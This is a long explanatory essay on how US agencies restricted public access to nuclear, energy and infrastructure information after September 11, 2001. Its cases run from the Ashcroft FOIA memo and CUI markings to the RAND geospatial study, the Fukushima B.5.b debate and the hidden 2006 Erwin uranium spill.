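The Justice Department represents agencies in court when someone sues over a refused FOIA request, so its policy on which refusals to defend affects how officials answer requests. In *The Freedom of Information Act*, a memorandum dated October 12, Ashcroft (2001) promised that the department would defend agencies' decisions unless they lacked "a sound legal basis" or put other agencies' ability to protect important records at risk.

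Ashcroft's predecessor, Janet Reno, had set a stricter test for withholding records in 1993. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, she told officials to use discretionary exemptions only if they could point to a foreseeable harm from disclosure. Suppose someone asked for an internal memo about a plan the agency had abandoned long ago, and Exemption 5, which protects internal advice, might cover it. Under Reno's policy the official should have released the memo unless doing so would cause some harm, while Ashcroft's policy let the official refuse simply because the exemption applied.

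Ashcroft did not mention terrorism or the attacks in the memorandum, although its date makes it easy to mistake for a counter-terrorism measure. He listed national security alongside law enforcement, business information and personal privacy, and wrote at greatest length about keeping officials' internal advice confidential. Rampton, writing for PR Watch, quoted the newsletter *Secrecy News* as calling the policy "only peripherally related" to fighting terrorism, and the text supports this description. The *San Francisco Chronicle* overstated the policy's effect when it wrote that Ashcroft had "quashed" FOIA, since he could not alter the exemptions and requesters could still sue. Attorney General Eric Holder brought back a foreseeable harm standard in 2009, and Congress wrote one into FOIA in 2016.

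### Card's order to review everything

On March 19, 2002, White House chief of staff Andrew Card told agencies to immediately re-examine how they identified and protected information about weapons of mass destruction and other information that someone could misuse to harm the country. They had 90 days to report on their progress. The Department of Justice's *Guidance on Homeland Security Information Issued* reproduces his memorandum and the attached instructions, which three officials responsible for classification and FOIA policy wrote.

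Those instructions told agencies to classify, or reclassify, information that could reasonably be expected to help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. They described "sensitive but unclassified" information only as sensitive material related to homeland security that might not meet the standards for classification. In each case, officials were to consider both the need to protect such information and the benefits of openly exchanging scientific and technical information. When a FOIA request arrived, they were to follow Ashcroft's memorandum and consider in particular Exemption 2, for critical infrastructure, and Exemption 4, for information that companies had volunteered.

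The guidance therefore called for a balance but gave officials little help in striking it. It set no threshold like the "clear and significant" benefit to an attacker that the NRC's staff proposed a few weeks later, listed no examples, and did not ask agencies to tell the public what they had removed. The Supreme Court's 2011 *Milner* decision later removed part of the guidance's legal basis by ending the broad reading of Exemption 2.

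Critics noticed the vagueness at once. Nextgov's *Latest info scrub worries public interest advocates* (2002) reported fears that the order would remove information valuable for public safety, and CBS News reported that critics expected the government to withdraw thousands of documents. Route Fifty's *Some feds welcome order to scrub Web* (2002) overstated the order, saying that Card had told agencies to remove sensitive weapons information immediately, when the step he required immediately was a review. The same article quoted Alfonso Aguilar, an Energy Department spokesman, who said the memorandum clarified but did not change a review under way since September 11. Energy Secretary Abraham (2002) passed the instruction on to his department on May 30 and repeated Card's point that officials should not release sensitive information merely because it was old.

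### Energy infrastructure, pipelines and a CD-ROM

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines and gas pipelines and licenses most private hydroelectric dams, acted on October 11, 2001. It stopped offering the public detailed maps and specifications of energy facilities through its website and reference room, and told people to file FOIA requests for them. In February 2003 its Order No. 630 turned this stopgap into a permanent category, Critical Energy Infrastructure Information (CEII). To qualify, information had to meet four conditions:

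- it concerned the production, transport or distribution of energy;
- it could be useful to someone planning an attack on critical infrastructure;
- it was already exempt from mandatory disclosure under FOIA;
- it did more than give a facility's location.

When NRC Commissioner McGaffigan changed his vote to support a looser screening test, he pointed to FERC's "could be useful" standard. But under the third condition, FERC applied that standard only to information that FOIA already allowed it to withhold. The NRC used similar words without that condition to decide what to leave out of its public library, so its rule also covered information that no FOIA exemption protected.

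People who needed CEII could apply to a designated FERC official, explain why they needed it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This helped an engineer or a landowner with a case before the agency, but it was much less useful to a journalist, who could read the material but not publish it. FERC relied at first on its own rule-making power and the existing FOIA exemptions. In December 2015, Congress passed a specific statute that renamed the category to cover critical electric infrastructure and limited each designation to five years unless FERC renews it. The category later came up in a dispute over a dam above the Oconee reactors in South Carolina.

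The Department of Transportation's pipeline safety office restricted the National Pipeline Mapping System, an electronic map of the country's main gas and hazardous liquid pipelines, to government officials and pipeline operators. No new law required this. People living near pipelines had a recent reason to want the maps, because a petrol pipeline had ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and the fire killed three people. The department later put a limited version back online that shows one county at a time and doesn't let users zoom in closely. The full data remain restricted. This seems a better compromise than most, since residents can find out whether a pipeline runs nearby while attackers get less help in choosing a precise target.

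The third case went furthest. On October 12, 2001, the Superintendent of Documents, who runs the programme that supplies federal publications to libraries, told those libraries to destroy a U.S. Geological Survey CD-ROM describing the reservoirs and watersheds that supply public drinking water. The Survey had requested the recall, and the government could enforce it because publications in the programme remain federal property. The Survey does not appear to have reissued the disc. The NRC had reopened its website within a week of closing it, but libraries could not restore discs they had destroyed. In April 2002 the NRC told librarians that it might recall some of its own documents through the same office, or issue edited versions.

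### Fifty-six labels

Agencies were told to protect sensitive information but not what counted as sensitive, so each used its own labels. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 26 of them for its report *Information Sharing* (2006). They reported 56 designations for sensitive but unclassified information, 16 of them at a single agency. Some of these designations predated the attacks.

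Agencies also sometimes put different labels on similar information, or the same label on very different kinds. Thirteen agencies used "For Official Use Only", which had no criteria in law. One used a label that did have legal criteria, for infrastructure information. Most agencies did not limit which employees could apply a label, and most neither trained staff to apply labels nor periodically checked how they were applied.

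GAO worried mainly that agencies could not share information about terrorism with one another, a failure that many people blamed for the attacks. More than half of the agencies reported difficulties in sharing information. GAO pointed out that poor controls on marking could lead agencies to withhold too much or to release sensitive material. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO, for example, that state and local partners had sometimes posted the department's sensitive material on public websites.

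*Pseudosecrets* (2006), an audit of the same markings, found that nobody monitored or reported on how agencies used them, and that the public had no procedure for challenging one. Classified documents had both kinds of check, so an agency could face less scrutiny for restricting a harmless document than for classifying a dangerous one.

### Controlled Unclassified Information

In November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which replaced the agencies' labels with a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the system. The detailed regulation followed in 2016. According to its opening provisions (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), the old "patchwork" had led to inconsistent marking and to restrictions that were unclear or stricter than necessary.

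The main improvement is that officials may mark a document as CUI only if a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control the information in it. Under the old system, an official could stamp a document "Official Use Only" because it looked sensitive. SGI is a category of CUI but keeps its own rules, since Congress wrote them. The regulation also lets people who lawfully hold a document dispute its marking. Members of the public who have never seen the document still cannot, so the complaint in *Pseudosecrets* still applies in part.

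Agencies have been slow to adopt the system. On September 2, 2026, almost sixteen years after Obama's order, ISOO reminded all agencies in its *Executive Agent Guidance on Implementation of CUI Program* (2026) that they were required to have a CUI programme in place. The guidance also withdrew ISOO's 2020 notice on deadlines. The same day, ISOO (2026) announced a second notice that revised the waiver requirements. It is hard to judge from outside how many agencies have finished, partly because ISOO relies heavily on their self-reports.

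Agencies that have a programme can still mark documents incorrectly. ClearanceJobs' *Inspector General Finds CUI Practices Lacking at DoD* (2023) described an audit that found the Defense Department's practice inconsistent and ineffective. The Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the audit out of concern that officials were using CUI to weaken oversight. The inspector general blamed mistakes and found no deliberate abuse, but one point of confusion was whether members of Congress counted as federal government officials, which affects who may see a marked document. In January 2026 the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) again raised concerns about how parts of the department were marking documents.

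### The Energy Department's unpublished reactor rules

The most recent case began outside this system of markings. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental reactors, aiming to start them by July 4, 2026. The department has long regulated its own reactors through internal directives called orders. It can change these without public comment, although it had traditionally published them. Under the new Reactor Pilot Program, the orders would also govern private companies' reactors, some of them outside government laboratories.

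On January 28, 2026, NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had rewritten more than a dozen orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. The reporter, Brumfiel (2026), calculated that the new versions were more than 750 pages shorter, a cut of about two-thirds. A single 23-page order replaced seven security directives totaling over 500 pages, and dropped detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. Another order had prohibited most radioactive discharges into sewers that the federal government did not own, but its replacement said only that companies should avoid them.

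The department told NPR that it rewrote the rules to "expedite our review process while maintaining safety and security standards" and that removing unnecessary rules would encourage innovation. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities* gives the same purpose and cites Trump's order. Neither the statement nor the policy mentions terrorism or any danger in publishing the rules.

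The department said less about why it had kept the orders from the public. It came closest to an explanation when it said that companies had received early copies as part of an "iterative effort" and that it expected to publish the directives later in the year. That would make sense for drafts, but the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and no draft marking. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, asked why rules that the department could share with companies could not also be public. Her objection to the secrecy is more persuasive because she did not oppose every change. She agreed that one principle the orders dropped, keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, deserved reconsideration.

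FOIA may also have required the department to publish its orders. The NRC task force whose 2005 report Cyr and Reyes forwarded to the Commission wrote that FOIA's rule against "secret law" requires agencies to disclose documents with the force and effect of law. Orders that decide whether a company may start a reactor closely resemble such documents, though the department could argue that the orders bind companies only through their agreements with it.

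NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that, in reply to a FOIA request, the department said the orders were on its Idaho office's website. They had appeared there within about a month of the first story. The published orders included the security rules, which makes it harder to argue that secrecy had protected anyone. By then, companies had begun to rely on the new orders, and two companies had already completed a preliminary safety analysis with the department. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the publication "long overdue".

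The department's rules may now matter for ordinary commercial reactors too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' press release *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) said the NRC had agreed to limit its own reviews of facilities that the department had authorised. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that on October 22 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from the department's programme. An applicant could therefore enter the NRC's public licensing process with much of its reactor's safety case already settled under the department's orders.

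The department has kept revising directives. In August 2026 it announced that it had changed 46 of those governing its laboratories and production plants and cancelled four. In a November 20 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate who had influenced the changes and what criteria the department had used.

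Congress has moved towards requiring disclosure. The House passed the Department of Energy Nuclear Transparency Act by voice vote on November 11 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), though the Senate still has to pass it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (2026), the bill would require the department to announce and summarize changes to its safety directives within 72 hours, and to publish the safety analyses behind its decisions. Under that rule, the department could not have kept the 2025 rewrite quiet for months. But it could withhold classified, commercial and other protected information, including CUI, from the analyses, so the officials who apply the CUI marking would have considerable say over what is published.

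## Who could have used the withheld information?

The agencies defended most of their removals by arguing that attackers could use the documents, and al Qaeda had considered attacking nuclear plants. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who conceived the September 11 plot, told interrogators that he had first proposed hijacking ten aircraft and crashing nine of them, with nuclear power plants among the targets. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), Osama bin Laden was not convinced that this plan was practical.

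The idea came up again in July 2001, when Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, told Ramzi Binalshibh, his contact with al Qaeda's leaders, that he had considered attacking a nuclear facility he had seen on practice flights near New York. The Commission did not name the facility. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that it was "presumably" Indian Point, on the Hudson River north of the city. Binalshibh said the other pilots disliked the idea because they thought the facility was in restricted airspace, which would rule out reconnaissance flights and make a shootdown more likely. The target also had little symbolic value, and senior leaders had not approved it.

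This evidence comes from captured men, and the Commission doubted some of what Mohammed said about himself. If it is right, a mistaken belief about the plant's defences helped to protect it, since Lyman writes that the airspace was not protected. This is a reason to keep attackers uncertain about a plant's defences. But Atta found the plant by flying near it, and he and the others could have corrected their mistake with an ordinary aeronautical chart. One of the pilots bought three charts in Miami the following month. The Commission mentions no government document about the plant in its account of the episode.

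### Why officials preferred to withhold

Documents are more useful to an attacker once he has chosen a plant, because he then needs to know where the control room and power supplies are, which weaknesses matter and how the guards operate. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study of what federal data could offer terrorists, the research organisation RAND found that public sources contained little of this information. A single accurate drawing could therefore help him considerably.

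The internet also made searching easier and safer. Someone watching a plant from the road may attract a guard's attention, but searching the NRC's online library from another country carries very little risk. An online searcher can also compare dozens of plants to find the weakest, which would be hard to do in person.

Withholding is also easier to reverse than publishing. The NRC can release a report later if its caution proves unnecessary, but it cannot recall one that strangers have copied. If the report helps someone cause a meltdown, the damage will last for decades. An official who is unsure whether a report is dangerous therefore has some reason to withhold it.

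This argument works well for a drawing of vital equipment, but it is weaker as a general rule because it would justify withholding almost anything an attacker could conceivably use. It also assumes that delay does no lasting harm, which is false if the report would have led someone to fix a dangerous fault in time.

### What RAND found in federal data

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the military and the intelligence services, commissioned the RAND study. The study covered geospatial information, meaning any information tied to a place, from nautical charts to databases of industrial sites. RAND partnered with the U.S. Geological Survey, which had asked for the recall of its own CD-ROM on water supplies.

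The researchers imagined a series of attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, estimated the damage, and worked out what information each attack would need. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, across 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information. From these they selected 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. They also searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites to see what an attacker could find elsewhere.

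Fewer than 6 per cent of the 629 datasets (at most 37) looked potentially useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1 per cent (at most six) looked both useful and hard to replace from other sources. RAND found none that were essential to an attacker. By the time RAND published its findings, agencies had withdrawn the few useful, hard-to-replace datasets or put them behind passwords.

Few of the datasets were unique. For example, a federal website showed where an offshore platform called Houchin was, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a Santa Barbara County map, so removing the federal page would not have hidden the location. Agencies had also withheld some details long before 2001. Nextgov's *Rand* (2004) quoted Beth Lachman, one of the researchers, who compared this to a bank not advertising where its video cameras are.

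RAND had deliberately looked for sensitive datasets, so the share among all federal data was probably even lower. But other features of the study may have made the risk look smaller than it was. RAND left out classified information and anything that agencies already withheld under FOIA. It did not examine what an attacker might learn by combining sources, which is the concern behind the mosaic theory. Agencies had also been removing pages since October 2001, so the search may have missed some of the most revealing ones. RAND wrote that it could not conclude whether federal geospatial information gave attackers a special benefit.

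The result supports some of the NRC's removals and undermines others. RAND thought that restricting information about where targets are would rarely hinder an attacker, because so many other sources have it. This fits the NRC's decision in November 2004 to let its staff release the coordinates of facilities. But RAND also advised looking more closely at any public source that gives up-to-date details of a site's internal layout or security perimeter, and the NRC withheld drawings with such details under both of its tests. The study barely covers the accident analyses and operating procedures that the NRC also removed, since most of them are not geospatial. RAND noted that attackers would get much of their technical knowledge from engineering textbooks and people who understood the type of plant.

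RAND also proposed a test for officials. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), which announced the study that March, lists three questions:

- Would the information be useful to attackers?
- Can they get it from other sources?
- Would withholding it cost legitimate users more than it gained in security?

The standard the NRC adopted two months later covers only the first question, although the staff's guidance that October added the second. It is harder for any agency to judge what the public loses when information is withheld. RAND found no comprehensive, accepted study of the value of public access to such data, so an official can easily picture an attack but has only a vague idea of that loss.

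The security gain from withholding information is uncertain too, because attackers can adapt. RAND pointed out that a group without the plans of one building can attack another part of the site or use a weapon that needs less precise aim. It can also choose a different target. Withholding details of one plant may redirect an attack rather than prevent it, although this still helps if attacking the new target would do less harm than attacking a reactor.

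### The papers left in the libraries

Congressman Gordon was baffled that the NRC would withhold documents online but leave paper copies in local libraries. NBC News then sent reporters with hidden cameras to read them. Thomas Kean, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, told the network that the government had given terrorists "an easy map" to nuclear facilities.

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC's main public document room refused him papers he could read in dozens of local reading rooms. He concluded that the agency must be wrong in one place or the other, but he did not say which. In 2004 he had agreed that sensitive papers should come off the website.

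Steven Aftergood, a long-standing critic of government secrecy, defended the NRC for treating local reading rooms differently from an online database. He argued in *Secrecy News*, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that reading rooms serve the people who live near a plant, while anyone in the world can search an online database. He wrote that the NRC might aim for perfect consistency if it had unlimited money and no other duties, but its money was limited and it had other work to do. He also worried that scolding officials for too little secrecy would make them withhold more.

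Aftergood's distinction explains why the NRC treated the website differently from a library near the Limerick reactors. It explains Lochbaum's example less well, because the main document room also held paper. The NRC could have replied that the room took requests by telephone and e-mail from the whole country, so it was more like the website than a local library. But a specialist who wanted to check a plant's safety might still have had to travel to a distant library for papers the NRC kept in its own building.

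Aftergood also wrote that unclassified reports on plant security and vulnerability, some of them quite graphic, had been in reading rooms for decades and had never contributed to a safety or security hazard. This counts against Kean's "easy map". If the papers had made an attack easy, we might expect al Qaeda to have shown more interest in them. Its pilots decided against a nuclear target partly because they thought it would be hard to hit.

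But the absence of attacks does not prove that the papers were harmless. Suppose the reading rooms had been open for thirty years and attacks happened at random at a steady rate of one every ten years. There would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, thirty years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above roughly one a decade, and one attack a decade on nuclear plants would still be terrible. We can learn even less from the record about how much the documents add to the rate, because nobody can observe the same thirty years without them. Investigators might also never learn that someone had read a report and then given up.

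Supporters of secrecy can't cite the years since 2001 as evidence that the removals worked either, because paper copies remained available throughout. Few people seem to have wanted to attack an American reactor before or since 2001, so history is little help in measuring the danger. It is probably better to judge each document by what it would let an attacker do that he couldn't do otherwise.

### People who needed the information to protect themselves

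People other than attackers could also use these documents, as the NRC task force's example of evacuation routes showed. Cyr and Reyes told the Commission that officials should weigh the nature of the threat, the likelihood of harm and the information's usefulness to an attacker against the public's benefit from release. They added that the decision often depended on technical judgement, so no list of forbidden subjects could settle it.

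The NRC did not strike that balance consistently, since it withdrew reactor emergency plans and later withheld new papers on emergency planning by default. Residents may have had other sources, such as their local government, but checking whether the plan for their town was realistic would have been harder.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 shows what can happen when people lack such information. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that only 20 per cent of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation on the first evening. Some people fled into areas with high radiation because the authorities had not given them the monitoring results. The investigators, appointed by the Japanese parliament, blamed poor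 preparation and negligence rather than secrecy for security reasons, but the effect on a family choosing an evacuation route would have been much the same.

### B.5.b and Fukushima

Fukushima also raised the question of whether American secrecy had kept a safety measure from people who needed it. After September 11 the NRC considered what would happen if an aircraft destroyed a large part of a reactor site. In 2002 it ordered every reactor licensee to prepare for this, and engineers still call the measures "B.5.b", after the section of the order. Licensees must have equipment and written procedures ready to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel pools, and to protect the containment around the reactor, after a large fire or explosion. Although terrorism prompted the order, a plant that has lost its power and much of its machinery needs the same equipment and procedures whatever the cause.

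The NRC put the general requirement into its published regulations in 2009, seven years after the order. Because the details concerned security, they were still secret when the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote about them in April 2011, a month after the accident.

The earthquake cut the Fukushima plant off from outside power, and the tsunami flooded the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors lost cooling, which damaged their fuel. The Japanese parliament's investigators concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had passed the B.5.b measures on to the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and TEPCO had adopted them.

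This wording implies that NISA had at least some account of the measures, so American secrecy had not completely hidden them from the Japanese government. The investigators cited the episode as an example of NISA's negative attitude to new knowledge from abroad, and blamed NISA and TEPCO. It is harder to say whether the accident would have gone differently if the NRC had published the details.

If the NRC had published the order in 2002, perhaps with the location of the equipment blacked out, a Japanese engineer, journalist or local official could have learned of it without depending on NISA and asked TEPCO what it would do in the same situation. This is the best argument that secrecy did harm. But from 2009 anyone could read the general requirement in American regulations, and two years later TEPCO still had not put such measures in place.

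The equipment would also have had to work in time. According to TEPCO's analysis, fuel in Unit 1 began to emerge from its cooling water about two and a half hours after the tsunami's peak, when debris blocked the roads and workers had lost lighting and instruments. Backup pumps stored near sea level might have flooded too. The chances look better at Units 2 and 3, where some cooling continued longer. Unit 3 went almost seven hours without water injection on March 13 before workers started pumping in fresh water, and Unit 2's emergency cooling system ran until March 14. Good preparation might therefore have saved one or two reactors, if not all three.

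American experts disagreed about how well the measures would work. Through a FOIA request filed before the accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained internal NRC papers about a study of severe accidents at two American plants. One was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which has the same type of reactor as the damaged units at Fukushima. The B.5.b measures included ways to keep a steam-driven cooling system running after its batteries died. In an e-mail of July 2010, an NRC employee reported concern that nobody had properly reviewed whether such strategies would work in a severe accident. Another paper called it "speculative" to assume success when so little was known about conditions after the event.

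Five days after the Union received these papers, the NRC's chairman and a nuclear company's president cited the post-2001 measures to reassure a Senate subcommittee. The Union is a critic of the agency and chose which documents to quote, but the doubts came from the NRC's own staff. Because the details were secret, outside engineers could not easily judge who was right. Fukushima provided some evidence, since the same kind of cooling system in Unit 2 ran for nearly three days after the reactor lost battery power. Nobody had planned for this, and Japanese investigators counted it among the coincidences that kept the accident from being worse.

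Finally, TEPCO would have had to act on what it read, and its record suggests that it might not have. According to Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of an independent inquiry ten years after the accident, the company's own engineers reassessed the tsunami risk, and in spring 2008 a contractor calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, where the ground stood 10 metres above the sea. The engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall, but in July their superiors decided to keep the old estimate while a professional society did more research. In 2009 the company also turned down a proposal for a joint team to work on countermeasures.

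NISA was no more willing. The National Diet of Japan's investigators found that it had told operators they need not consider a prolonged loss of power, then asked the operators to write the justification. Portable pumps cost much less than a seawall, so TEPCO might have accepted B.5.b even though it put off larger works. But TEPCO had shelved its own calculation for its own plant, so it probably would not have acted on a foreign order about fires and explosions unless someone forced it to.

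TEPCO's own information was the most likely to create that pressure. If residents had known in 2008 about the forecast of a wave 5.7 metres higher than the ground under the plant, they would have had a much stronger case than any American document could have given them. The public did not learn how managers had dealt with the engineers' proposals until the engineers testified in court, from 2017 onwards.

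## How did a uranium spill stay hidden for more than a year?

The effects of American secrecy are easier to trace in the small town of Erwin, Tennessee, than at Fukushima. In March 2006 a company spilled highly enriched uranium at its plant there, in an accident that could have killed a worker. The NRC investigated, changed the company's licence and offered the public a hearing, but marked the papers so that the public could not see them. The plant's neighbours had no public account of the spill until spring 2007.

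### The secret policy of 2004

Nuclear Fuel Services has supplied fuel for the Navy's reactors since the 1960s. The company and BWX Technologies of Lynchburg, Virginia, were the only two the NRC had licensed to make, possess and store highly enriched uranium, according to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, compared with 0.7 per cent for natural uranium. The company also "downblended" government stocks, mixing weapons-grade uranium with natural uranium to make fuel for ordinary power stations.

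In 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors reviewed the NRC's website and found information that it thought needed protection. On May 10 it sent the NRC a classified letter asking it to remove its files on both plants from public view. Klein (2007), the NRC's chairman, later told Congress that the office had given specific examples of how the published information could pose security risks. The concern was reasonable, because highly enriched uranium is the material a bomb-maker would most like to steal.

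The NRC went well beyond those examples. That August it removed 1,740 documents from its public archive, and its staff began marking all new correspondence about the two plants' naval work Official Use Only. *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public* (Pierson, 2005) extended the marking to e-mails, meeting notices and inspection reports, with a few exceptions. Pierson, who ran the division responsible for fuel plants, wrote that most papers on the two plants did not need the usual screening, and justified this partly with the mosaic theory. If members of the public asked what to do with copies they already had, staff were to suggest destroying them.

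The NRC also marked the policy itself, a staff paper numbered SECY-04-0155, Official Use Only. Klein gave five reasons for the marking, including that the paper referred to a classified request and described the collections from which staff would remove documents. These are reasons to black out passages, but they don't explain why the NRC never announced the general rule. Pierson's plan included an answer telling callers that most information on the plants was no longer public, but only people who noticed that information was missing and called would hear it.

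Accounts differ on who made the decision. Klein told Congress that the staff had established the policy and informed the Commission. Pierson had written two years earlier that the staff were following the Commission's direction.

### How a leak could start a chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the material as well as the quantity. Most neutrons escape from a thin pipe or a shallow puddle before they hit anything, while more of them stay inside a compact tank. Water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Less than a kilogram dissolved in water can go critical in the worst arrangement, compared with tens of kilograms of bare metal.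 Plants therefore limit how much material they keep in one place and use vessels whose shape lets neutrons escape.

In a criticality accident in a solution, the liquid heats up and bubbles, which usually interrupts the reaction. This is very different from a bomb, but the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007) describes the spill in Erwin. The company wanted to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Workers drained the filters inside it but did not reseal the system tightly. On March 6, during the next transfer of uranium solution, about 35 litres (nine gallons) leaked into the glovebox and ran through its drains to the floor. Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but supervisors had assumed it was natural uranium left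 over from testing. The Associated Press reported that a supervisor discovered the leak after seeing yellow liquid run under a door into a hallway.

Criticality was possible in the glovebox, because of its size and shape, and in an elevator pit where the liquid could have collected. The NRC wrote that the whole transfer would have been more than enough for criticality "in different circumstances", but it did not claim this of the 35 litres that leaked. The spill hurt nobody, but the NRC thought a criticality accident would probably have exposed at least one worker to enough radiation to cause acute illness or death.

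The company later filled the pit with concrete. The NRC wrote that the company had stopped processing highly enriched uranium in the affected area, and that inspectors carried out three reviews before "this portion of the facility" restarted. Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), summarizing a *New York Times* story, therefore seems too broad in reporting that the spill closed the plant for seven months.

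### The hearing notice that nobody could read

Some local officials knew about the spill. Klein wrote that the NRC had given Tennessee's radiation office its inspection report on June 9, 2006, and that its resident inspector had talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the accident. The inspection report was Official Use Only, so residents could not read it.

The NRC and the company then settled the case through mediation. The NRC's order of February 21, 2007 imposed no fine but required changes to the company's "safety culture", the habits and priorities that determine how people treat risks. In the order, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy*, both sides acknowledged that earlier enforcement had not stopped violations from recurring and that a deficient safety culture appeared to have contributed.

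The order amended the plant's licence. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing on such changes to anyone whose interests they affect and who requests one, so the order gave people 20 days to ask. But the NRC had marked the order, including the notice of hearing rights, Official Use Only, and nobody requested a hearing within the 20 days.

Congressmen asked whether the NRC had realised in 2004 that its policy would have this effect. Klein replied that the NRC "did not explicitly address these issues". It had continued to publish notices of significant licensing actions at the two plants, including one offering a hearing on BWX Technologies' licence renewal, which appeared on the day of the Erwin spill. But he conceded that most licence amendments and proposed enforcement actions had not been made public. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell,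 Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007) reported 45 hidden licence amendments.

The NRC published the order on July 30, 2007, with a new 20-day period for requesting a hearing, and received six requests. By then newspapers had reported the spill, so a public notice in February might have attracted fewer. Since a 1983 appeals court decision, the NRC has been able to limit hearings on its enforcement orders to whether the order should stand. A neighbour who wanted a fine would therefore probably have failed, but the 2004 policy denied neighbours the chance to request a hearing.

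### How the plant's name came out

The spill became public because a different law, Section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, requires the NRC to tell Congress about events it judges significant for public health or safety, including the date and place of each. The reports were originally quarterly, but a 1995 law made them annual, which accounts for some of the delay.

The NRC at first planned to withhold the plant's location. Its *Draft Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* lists "location withheld for security reasons" and wrongly gives the date as May 4, 2006. But the draft also mentions the "Blended Low Enrichment Uranium process", the name of Nuclear Fuel Services' downblending project, so anyone who followed the industry could have worked out which plant it was. According to the *Times* story *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*, Gregory Jaczko,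 one of the five commissioners, argued in a memo that became public that an informed person could identify the company from other public documents, and he named it. The Associated Press reported that the commissioners then took a special vote to identify the plant despite the 2004 policy.

The final report went to Congress in April 2007, more than 13 months after the spill, and appeared in the Federal Register on May 4. The report named Erwin but omitted the draft's statement that the spill had happened in the downblending facility. Readers could easily assume that the accident involved Navy fuel, and World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* described it that way.

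The Associated Press revealed the 2004 policy in May, and on July 3 the leaders of the House energy committee complained to the NRC. In a letter in the NRC's files, the Republicans, Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, agreed that the agency should withhold sensitive security information but wrote that the policy also covered many documents "of no security significance". The Democrats, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, said much the same. A week later, committee staff with security clearances read the classified letter that had prompted the policy. Dingell and Stupak still welcomed the end of the policy that September, which suggests that the classified letter contained nothing that justified so broad a rule.

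### A naval secret and everything else about the site

Klein defended the secrecy about the spill by saying that the papers described how the plant handled highly enriched uranium inside its high-security area. He added that downblending could raise the same concerns as naval work because it starts with the same material. This is a fair point, since a thief could want the uranium whether it was meant for a submarine or a power station. It could justify withholding the layout of the pipes, or where and when uranium moved through the building, but not the fact that supervisors had dismissed reports of yellow liquid.

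The report to Congress shows that the NRC could explain the spill without describing the design of naval fuel or the plant's guards. In about a page, it gives the volume, causes, danger and repairs. When the agency released the February order, it wrote in *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007) that the order "does not identify current security issues".

The staff had also been stricter than their own plan required. Under Pierson's exceptions, they were supposed to individually screen papers on the downblending project, papers on work outside the high-security area, and information that the companies had not marked Official Use Only. The spill happened in the downblending facility, so the papers about it seem to have qualified for that screening. The agency's spokesman, David McIntyre, told the Associated Press that it might be difficult to separate the company's naval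 work from its commercial work.

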